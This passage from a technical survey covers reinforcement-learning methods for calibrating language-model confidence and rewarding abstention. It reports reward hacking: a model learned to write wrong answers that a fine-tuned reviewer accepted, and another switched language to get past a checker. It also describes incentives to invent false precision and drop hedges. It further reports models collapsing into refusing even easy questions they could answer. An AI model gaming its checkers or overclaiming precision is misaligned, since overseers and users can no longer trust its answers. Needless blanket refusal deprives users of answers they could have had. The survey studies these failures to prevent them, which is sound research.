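| GRPO | 57.4%, 0.37 | 70.6%, 0.20 | 58.1%, 0.18 |
| RLCR | 56.5%, 0.14 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 55.3%, 0.08 |
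| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.13 | 72.2%, 0.22 | 57.6%, 0.15 |

DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in both papers, but the calibration results differed. Ma and colleagues found DCPO slightly better calibrated, while Fan and colleagues, who averaged over three training runs, found RLCR better calibrated on both maths and code. On maths, DCPO's ECE was no lower than plain GRPO's.

The loss of accuracy from RLCR also looks smaller in Ma and colleagues' results when the models are given the same task. GRPO scored 60.4%, the figure they emphasise, without being prompted to state its confidence. When prompted to do so, it scored 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR. The gap was larger on AIME 2024 (40.0% against 32.8%), but that is a difference of only about two problems out of 30. Fan and colleagues found RLCR two to three points less accurate than GRPO.

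An ablation gives more direct support for splitting the rewards. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and its ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26. Damani and colleagues had less success with another kind of separation, in which they trained a finished RLVR model's analysis and confidence without changing its answers. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Separation protected accuracy in both cases, but in the second the model's confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

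### Adjusting the probability of the answer

Some methods train the model's token probabilities instead of asking it to write a number. Yaldiz and colleagues, who had traced overconfidence to decision tokens that only copy the reasoning's conclusion, train the decision token separately. They apply GRPO to the rest of the response and a prediction loss to the decision token. This loss pushes the decision's probability towards 1 if the decision is right, and pushes all the possible labels towards equal probability if it is wrong.

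They chose equal probabilities because a stronger penalty could make the model reason towards "unsafe" and then write "safe". The choice has a cost, though. With $K$ labels and a decision that has probability $p$ of being right, the loss is lowest when the token's probability is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

When there are two labels and an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the best token probability is 90%. The method therefore leaves some overconfidence by design, especially when there are few labels.

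The method lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test set, usually with little change in accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on content moderation, ECE fell from 0.11 under GRPO to 0.07, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 88.5%. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.7 points. Supervised tuning still had a lower ECE in nine of the 12 combinations. The method also needs a fixed list of labels, so it suits moderation and multiple-choice questions better than open-ended ones.

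### Rewarding agreement between samples

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) train sampling confidence instead of stated confidence for open-ended questions. They object that stated confidence can vary between responses that give the same answer, which they show in a model trained with RLCR. In their view, training stated confidence calibrates how a model reports confidence but does not change its underlying uncertainty.

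Their method, CSR (calibration with semantic reward), compares the meanings of the rollouts in a group. A right answer earns extra reward for agreeing with the others, while a wrong answer earns extra for disagreeing. If $a_j$ is the share of other rollouts that agree with rollout $j$, its reward is

$$R_j = y_j + \lambda\bigl[y_j a_j + (1-y_j)(1-a_j)\bigr]$$

Suppose three of eight rollouts are right, four share the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$, the right rollouts earn 1.29 each, the four that share a wrong answer earn 0.57 each, and the one with the other wrong answer earns 1. Training therefore makes rollouts less likely to share a wrong answer, so agreement becomes a better sign of correctness.

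The agreement reward helps only if wrong answers can vary. In the earlier 60/40 example, which has only two candidate answers, the average agreement reward equals the ordinary expected reward, so both are highest when the model always answers A.

The reward can also be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. Yu and colleagues raise $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so near the end a wrong answer that no other rollout shares earns 1.2, while the only right answer in a group earns 1. On HotpotQA, all three models they tested were less accurate with CSR than with RLVR, by 0.8 to 3.8 points. With the agreement reward alone, Llama's accuracy fell to about 3%.

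To measure confidence, they sample 16 responses, group them by meaning and calculate how widely the responses are spread across the groups. Confidence is 100% if all 16 agree and 50% if they split evenly between two meanings. The table gives ECE and then AUROC, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, agreement between samples | 0.19, 0.77 | 0.26, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.75 |
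| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.16, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.18, 0.68 |
| CSR, agreement between samples | 0.11, 0.83 | 0.11, 0.87 | 0.13, 0.80 |

CSR also beat RLVR on both scores in every comparison under four other ways of measuring agreement, so the improvement doesn't depend on one formula. The comparison with RLCR is less even because RLCR gets its confidence from a single response, while CSR needs 16 responses and 120 comparisons between them.

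### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues keep confidence within a single response but avoid sampling a number. They found that models trained to write a percentage end up using only a few values, so many right and wrong answers share the same one. Averaging over the probabilities of the digits the model could have written keeps information that the written number loses. This improved AUROC for every method, including a rise from 0.78 to 0.86 for the plain GRPO model on maths.

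Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and a written analysis, a program reads the probabilities of these tokens, $\pi_H$ and $\pi_L$, and calculates

$$c = \frac{\pi_H}{\pi_H + \pi_L}$$

If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the confidence $c$ is 75%, and it can take any value between 0 and 1. CREDO can calculate how each of the model's weights affects $c$ and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample a number and then make it more or less likely.

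CREDO also uses confidence to improve the answers, by giving more weight to surprising outcomes such as a confident mistake. In one training run, it reached 75.3% accuracy on maths with an ECE of 0.09. Without the extra weighting, accuracy was 72.1%, almost the same as DCPO's, so the weighting probably caused the gain.

Finer confidence values help when a system answers only the questions it is most sure about. On maths, CREDO had 372 possible confidence cut-offs, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. Among the most confident half of each method's answers, 98.6% were right for CREDO, 95.8% for DCPO and 95.2% for RLCR. Some of this advantage reflects CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

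CREDO's target is also biased for individual responses, because it includes the group average, as in DCPO. If the model can predict that a response has a 90% chance of being right on a question it gets right half the time, the best value of $c$ is 72.5%. Fan and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for less noise.

### Does the trained number change the prose?

A model can learn to report 60% confidence and still state its answer as a plain fact. None of these methods rewards a hedge in the answer itself. In RLCR, "probably 1/6" in the answer field can fail the checker even if the model then states a calibrated 60%. DCPO and CREDO train the answer and its reasoning for correctness alone, so the incentives for hedging there are much the same as under plain RLVR.

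RLCR and CREDO are most likely to change the prose in the uncertainty analysis, because a useful analysis can lead to better-calibrated confidence and so earn reward. To test whether this text contained useful information, Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether answers were right, some using RLVR responses and others using RLCR responses with the confidence number removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were better calibrated with the RLCR responses. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with either, apparently because it could detect weaknesses from the solution alone.

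The analysis can therefore help a weaker reader judge an answer. But it comes after the answer, in a separate field, so an application that displays only the answer would hide it. No published study appears to compare hedging in the final answers of models trained with and without these confidence rewards.

Developers could avoid relying on the model's wording by displaying its confidence as a number or converting that number into a fixed phrase, such as "about 60% sure". This works best for short answers. In a long answer, readers can't tell from a single percentage which claims are doubtful, the way they could from a well-placed "probably".

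## Rewarding abstention and setting confidence thresholds

Even if a model states its confidence accurately, someone still has to decide whether an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving. Rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer can make this decision part of training. Usually, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer incurs a penalty $L$.

### When answering pays

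If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)p - L$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. The table shows this threshold for four penalties, along with the average reward for an answer that has a 60% or 80% chance of being right.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold | Average reward at 60% | Average reward at 80% |
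|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

The first row is an ordinary exact-match checker. C. K. Chow published the threshold rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input.

Kalai and colleagues point out that penalizing errors is equivalent to giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The threshold is the same if "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3 points.

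If a model accurately estimated its chance of being right and answered only when that chance was at least the threshold, its accuracy on the questions it attempted would also be at least the threshold. We can check this from the model's total score, which is negative exactly when that accuracy is below the threshold.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model can't adjust to an undisclosed penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which include the scoring rule with each question. In February 2026 they tried this on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

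They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell of the table gives the score without this check, then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, $L=0$ | Rule unstated, $L=1$ | Rule stated, $L=0$ | Rule stated, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
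| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered plain accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. A developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject the check, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score. At $L = 0$, this was partly because the procedure changed. The model was told never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers.

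Stating a penalty of 1 also raised scores without the check, by 3 to 20 points. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Fewer than 90% of the answers they gave under a 90% threshold were right.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found an even weaker response. They told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers on maths, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong would average −1.6 points per question at a penalty of 25. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and a model may be better at detecting gaps in its knowledge than mistakes in its solutions.

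### Training with one fixed penalty

If stating a penalty isn't enough, developers can train with one. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention then earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1, instead of both getting the same score. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. If the other response is correct, the abstention gets an advantage of −1 and training discourages it.

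They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both ways and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. With the right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. With the penalty, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% incorrectly, avoiding nearly four wrong answers for each right answer it lost.

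Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several penalties. On difficult maths problems, Qwen3.5-4B gave 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong answers with no penalty. A penalty of 1 changed this to 87.6% and 6.3%, or about five fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per hundred problems. A penalty of 10 left about 63% right and 2.8% wrong. Choosing that model over the one trained with a penalty of 1 makes sense only if a wrong answer is more than about seven times as bad as a right answer is good.

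These models can also run in sequence, with the most cautious model trying each problem first and passing any it declines to a less cautious one. With five models, 90.0% of the final answers were right and 10.0% wrong, and the average problem needed only 1.6 attempts. Leaving out the model trained without a penalty gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong.

### Training one model for every threshold

Training a new model for each use is expensive. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on penalties from 0 to 10, stating the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models.

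*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure. Wu, Liu and colleagues chose a random threshold $t$ for each training question, stated it in the prompt and penalised wrong answers by the matching amount, $t/(1-t)$. After GRPO training on maths, Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused about equally often whatever the threshold. It refused some questions even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 100%. They attributed the failure to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

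They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state its confidence $q$. A program can apply any threshold afterwards by withholding answers with lower confidence. To get a training reward, they averaged the rewards the model would have earned at every threshold. They rescaled these so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t - 1$. With confidence $q$, the model answers at thresholds below $q$ and abstains at those above, so a right answer earns

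$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. These are exactly the rewards of RLCR, the combination of correctness and Brier score described earlier. Training with RLCR is therefore equivalent to preparing a model for all thresholds equally. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100% instead produces a reward based on the log score.

Wu and colleagues also took confidence from the extra network that PPO already trains to predict the reward. Training used only maths, but the table compares the methods on both BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and SimpleQA. Each cell gives accuracy, smoothed ECE, and AUROC.

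| Model | BeyondAIME | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1%, 0.63, 0.72 | 6.2%, 0.82, 0.56 |
| Trained to state confidence | 39.5%, 0.18, 0.90 | 5.8%, 0.46, 0.70 |
| Confidence from PPO's extra network | 38.7%, 0.06, 0.88 | 3.1%, 0.67, 0.73 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0%, 0.16, 0.71 | 43.8%, 0.10, 0.84 |

On maths, both methods separated right from wrong answers much better than GPT-5's stated confidence did. On SimpleQA, the model became better at ranking its answers, but its confidence remained far too high. With a 50% threshold, it would still have answered 40% to 46% of the questions wrongly. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the SimpleQA results that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects.

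They also extended the method to individual steps of a solution, which could show readers where a long answer is doubtful. The checker grades only the final answer, so the step confidences must be combined into one number. Multiplying them can give a wrong answer a suitably low confidence even when every step looks fairly safe. For example, ten steps at 80% confidence each give a product of 11%. Using the lowest step confidence instead gives the model a reason to mark the weakest step. This raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 before training to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product.

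### Why the stated threshold had no effect

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure of stated thresholds to GRPO's normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation turns two equally common rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, however far apart the rewards are. So if half the rollouts in a group abstain and half are wrong, a wrong answer gets the same advantage at a 50% threshold (reward −1) as at a 90% threshold (reward −9). The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

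The model can learn a threshold quite different from the stated one. If one rollout answers and seven abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The expected advantage of answering is then positive whenever $p$ is above 50%. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in general when answers are rare.

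He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. That created a new problem, because the penalty at a 99% threshold is 99, and a few such questions can dominate an update. Multiplying all three rewards by $1-t$ fixes this. A right answer then earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$ and an abstention earns 0, so the average reward for answering is

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

The threshold is still $t$, and no reward exceeds 1. Using these smaller rewards from the start weakened the signal so much that the model again ignored the threshold. Their method, RLEC, starts with the original rewards and gradually shifts to the smaller ones.

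They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mixture of maths and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, which supports their explanation.

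The table compares RLEC with ordinary RLVR and with an RLCR model paired with a program that withholds answers when the model's stated confidence is too low. The shortfall is how far accuracy on the answered questions falls below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds. The score is the average reward, where a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$.

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Average shortfall | Score |
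|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLVR | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30B, RLVR | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

RLEC stays closer to the threshold than RLCR, though RLCR scores better in the smaller model and RLEC in the larger one. RLEC also allows finer control. The RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of ten points, so thresholds of 72% and 78% had the same effect. RLEC's abstention rate on AIME problems changed fairly smoothly as the threshold moved in one-point steps.

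The shortfalls were small on average but large on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the 30-billion-parameter RLEC model fell short of the threshold by an average of 37 points, the same as the RLVR model. It declined more questions, but most of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Models that stop answering

Penalties can also make a model abstain on everything. If all eight rollouts for a question are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so the group gives no learning signal, even if the model would have answered correctly. If the model answers 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain at least one answer, and if it answers 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% do.

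Some training systems discard groups of rollouts that give no signal and sample new ones until they find useful groups. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't fix the problem. The system has to generate many more rollouts to find each useful group, so the reward's expected effect per rollout stays the same.

A drift penalty, which pulls the model back towards its reference copy, might also seem to help, since the reference copy still answers. But suppose the model answers with probability $a$, and $v$ is its score for answering relative to abstaining, with $v_0$ the reference copy's score. The average step for $v$, with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, is

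$$a(1-a)\bigl[(1+L)p - L - \beta(v - v_0)\bigr]$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. It multiplies both the reward and the pull towards the reference copy, so both shrink by the same proportion.

This factor slows learning but doesn't explain why a model would stop answering questions it can solve. If each question had its own score $v$, the model would still learn to answer those above the threshold. But real questions share the model's weights, so when answering everything would lose points on average, the push towards abstaining on hard questions also makes the model answer fewer easy ones.

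Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten updates, in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 100% in a control experiment that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which showed that the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones.

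A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten updates, but it started answering again after more than 6,000. Few developers would wait that long for a model to recover.

Other experiments show that penalties don't always lead to collapse. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but on only about 10% by step 300. The models in *TruthRL* didn't collapse either. Che and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them earned more reward than abstaining. That explanation doesn't fit all of *TruthRL*'s results. Without retrieved documents, even the accuracy-trained Llama model got only 43% of one test set right. With a penalty of 1, a model would lose points by answering every question in a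 set that hard, yet the model trained with the penalty still answered more than half of them.

Bottman and Oblomkov use a model's accuracy before training to predict when a penalty for wrong answers risks making it stop answering. If its answers are right with probability $p$ on average, answering everything starts to lose points when the penalty exceeds $p/(1-p)$. Their small maths model was right 70% of the time, which gives a critical penalty of about 2.3. It stopped answering at a penalty of about 9, but one run at about 3 kept answering. Training also makes the answers more accurate, so a model slightly past the critical penalty can recover if its accuracy rises enough for answering to gain points before it stops answering.

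They suggest starting with a mild penalty and raising it once the model's current accuracy exceeds the new threshold. They tested this schedule on a logic task in which the safe response was an unproved claim instead of "I don't know". In all three runs, models trained this way attempted a checkable proof in at least 67% of the cases that called for one. Models trained on the strict reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%.

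### Requiring an answer during training

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training, so a group of identical abstentions can never occur. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and a program applies the threshold only when people use the model. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, as RLCR does, but gives correctness more weight. With equal weights, a model whose accuracy and stated confidence are both zero gains no reward from a small improvement. With the extra weight on correctness, it does.

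In the 7-billion-parameter model, this produced 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05, and the model's confidence was above the threshold on 98% of questions. The smaller model improved less, with its Brier score falling from 0.27 to 0.22. However, the confidence came from a small predictor that read the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to write equally good confidence levels itself.

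*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) also requires the model to give an answer, followed by "sure" or "unsure". "Sure" earns a reward if at least half of the rollouts give the same answer, and "unsure" earns it otherwise. This keeps the model from learning to refuse every question, but it rewards "sure" for a wrong answer that most rollouts share.

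RLEC kept abstention in training and still avoided collapse. One possible reason is that many of its training prompts had low confidence thresholds, at which even a weak model gets a higher expected reward from answering than from abstaining. He et al. didn't test this explanation.

### Credit for abstaining on hard questions

Search agents, which look up documents over several steps before answering, are especially prone to abstaining because it takes much less work than searching. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a reward of 0.05 for abstaining. By the threshold rule, the model should then abstain only when it has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. It abstained on 99.9% of questions, although it reached 49% accuracy when trained without the abstention reward. When the model first learned to search from 5,000 examples, it abstained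 on only 24% of questions, even with a reward of 0.2.

Their method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question. They first estimate the chance $p_0$ that a model trained without abstention answers it correctly, treating anything below 5% as 5%. The starting reward for abstaining is

$$r = 1 - p_0^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. If $p_0$ is 20%, abstaining earns 0.80 with $\gamma = 1$ but only 0.28 with $\gamma = 0.2$. The method then lowers $r$ when the model refuses more often than the estimates predict and raises it when the model refuses less often.

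| Agent, after learning to search | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Training with AWA-RL produced about as many errors as training with the fixed reward, but four more correct answers per hundred questions. It also avoided collapse when training started without the 5,000 examples, and the refusal rate was 25% at the same setting.

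The resulting threshold depends on how difficult a question is, not on how harmful an error would be. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent should answer a question it usually gets wrong ($p_0 = 20\%$) only if it is more than 80% sure after searching. For a question it usually gets right ($p_0 = 90\%$), being more than 10% sure is enough. If the easy question is about a drug dose and the hard one is about a football score, the threshold is lower for the question where an error would do more harm.

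### Who should choose the threshold

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the consequences of the mistake. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the capacity limit of a lift. The direction of an error can matter too. Overstating the lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it, but a single penalty would treat both errors the same.

Abstaining has a cost too, if the user has to find the answer elsewhere or can't wait. If that cost is $d$, answering pays when

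$$p > \frac{L-d}{1+L}$$

With $L = 3$, a cost of 1 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%.

Developers who fix the confidence threshold during training set it for every later use. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each of their puzzle models under penalties other than the one it had trained with. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors carried no penalty. At a penalty of 20, it scored −2.36, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56. A model that suits a quiz could therefore do a lot of harm in a setting where errors have serious consequences.

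Users know best how serious a mistake would be for them, but they rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A company that builds a medical or legal product knows how serious errors typically are in that field, so it is better placed to set a default, which users could raise or lower. That requires a model that either reports its confidence or follows a stated threshold. The company would also need to check the accuracy of the model's answers on the kind of questions its product handles, because RLEC's results on obscure facts show that asking for 90% reliability doesn't guarantee it.

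A threshold can also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to have less knowledge of minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, so a reward based on past accuracy could train an agent to refuse more questions about them. People who ask these questions would then get fewer wrong answers, but also fewer answers overall.

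## Rewards for approximate answers and ranges

Suppose a user asks a model how many people live in a small town. The stored answer is the census figure of 4,217, but the model can only narrow the population to between 4,000 and 4,500. An answer of "4,263" is only about 1% too high, but the model has made up the last two digits. Readers tend to take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains, so "4,263" suggests that the figure comes from an actual count. A reward can encourage this false precision even when every answer is close to the truth.

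### Three ways to grade an estimate

A strict checker removes the comma and accepts only 4217. A checker with a 5% tolerance takes the first number written in digits and accepts anything from 4,007 to 4,427. A graded-error reward takes the same number $x$ and falls as the error grows:

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|x - 4217|}{4217}\right)$$

| Answer | Strict | 5% tolerance | Graded error |
|---|---|---|---|
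| "4,217" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "about 4,200" | 0 | 1 | 0.996 |
| "between 4,000 and 4,500" | 0 | 0 | 0.949 |
| "roughly four thousand" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "4,263" | 0 | 1 | 0.989 |

The strict checker gives no reward to the three approximate answers, or to most other qualified answers. The range best describes what the model knows, but it also fails the tolerance test because the program reads only "4,000", which is 5.1% too low. A program that took the midpoint, 4,250, would accept it. "Roughly four thousand" fails because it contains no digits, and it would still fail if the program converted the words to 4,000. The tolerance checker gives full reward to the invented "4,263".

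The strict checker rejects "4,263" too, but an exact guess has some chance of matching and "about 4,200" has none. If the model considers all 501 whole numbers from 4,000 to 4,500 equally likely, each exact guess has about a 0.2% chance of being right. This gives the model an incentive to invent digits. The incentive rarely affects training, though, because a group of eight different guesses contains the right one only 1.6% of the time, and the other groups give no signal.

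The stored answer also determines how precise a response must be. If the dataset stored the census figure rounded to 4,200, the checker would accept a plain "4,200" and reject the exact count.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

*MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a set of materials-science problems with figures, includes a problem that asks for the maximum load on a metal specimen. GPT-4o typically answered 57,915 newtons, which counted as correct because it rounds properly to three significant digits. OpenAI's o1 answered 58 kilonewtons, which counted as wrong because it has only two significant digits. The answers differ by 0.15%, and one input to the calculation is read off a graph.

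Larger studies count correct answers rejected for any reason. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used maths checkers, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of four maths datasets. One checker rejected more than half of the correct answers to a set of general science questions.

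*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to maths problems that a checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct. The paper's abstract describes this figure as a share of all responses, which would mean the checker had rejected far more correct answers. The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation, so rounding was not the main problem. This makes sense because most maths answers are exact, but it also makes these rates weak evidence of how checkers treat estimates.

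Wrongful rejections waste training questions. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' GRPO runs, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions, while the language-model judges found none for 35%. The 15% difference represents questions that could have taught the model something but gave no training signal. Adding a small language model to review the checker's rejections raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four maths tests from 51.8% to 54.5%. The researchers chose training questions known to cause wrongful rejections, so the benefit on ordinary data may be smaller. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with a comparable method on an ordinary maths dataset. But when they fine-tuned the reviewing model to be more accurate, the model in training learned to write wrong answers that it accepted.

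A model can also learn to avoid answer forms that a checker rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, a model switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Dropping "about" from "about 4,200" is a much smaller change. If the stored answer is 4,200, a strict checker rewards that change, just as it rewards dropping "probably".

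### What tolerance and graded error encourage

Under a 5% tolerance, a model with the same knowledge of the town can answer either "4,250" or "4,263" and pass about 85% of the time. Every guess within the tolerance earns the same reward, so the model no longer needs the exact digits, but it isn't discouraged from making them up either.

The width of the band is also hard to choose. For a population, 5% is reasonable, but for the year of the Battle of Waterloo, 1815, it would accept any date within 90 years. For a stored answer of 0, a percentage tolerance allows no error. The checker in Xin's audit that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 accepted every off-by-one answer when the stored number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. It would therefore reject 4,218 for the town but accept 42,171 for a city of 42,170, though both are off by one person. Such mistakes can be rare in practice.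 *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audited a checker on 1,200 outputs and found only two that it wrongly accepted for this reason.

A graded-error reward discourages random digits. If the true number is equally likely to be anywhere between 4,000 and 4,500, a model that picks a number at random from that range will be off by 167 people on average, while one that always answers 4,250 will be off by 125. When the reward falls in proportion to the error, the best answer is the median of what the model believes, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below.

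But the median doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. A model whose estimates of the population range from 4,200 to 4,300 should answer 4,250, and so should one whose estimates range from 0 to 8,500. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) estimates the uncertainty separately. It trains a model with PPO to make numerical predictions, using either a reward that falls linearly with the error or a bell-shaped one. As in Wu and colleagues' method, the confidence comes from PPO's extra network, where a low predicted reward means a large expected error. The answer is still a single number, so a reader who sees only the answer can't tell how uncertain it is.

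With GRPO, a reward based on graded error can also penalise harmless rounding. Suppose half the rollouts answer "4,217" and half "about 4,200". Their rewards differ by only 0.004, but normalisation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. Training here discourages the rounded answer as strongly as a strict checker would. The effect is much weaker if some rollouts are far off, because their low rewards increase the standard deviation.

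### Do models' ranges contain the truth?

A model can avoid these problems by giving a range and stating how likely it is to contain the true answer. In recent tests, such ranges contained the true answer much less often than the models claimed.

| Test | Claimed | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of figures in the news, 11 models | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Population statistics, 11 models | 95% | 9% to 44% |
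| Order-of-magnitude estimates, small models | 99% | about 65% on average |

The first row comes from *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which asked models 1,000 questions, such as how large the year's silver shortage would be. The models could search older news articles before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and DeepSeek v3.2 worst. Most models' ranges contained the truth more than 80% of the time for quantities between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time for quantities above 100,000. Still, all the models tended to give wider ranges where their estimates were worse.

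The much lower figures in the second row come from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, which asked about health, personality and jobs. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts, which asked for a percentage and a "95% confidence interval". Survey researchers use that term for the error from sampling a limited number of people. A model that interpreted it that way would give a range far too narrow to reflect its own uncertainty.

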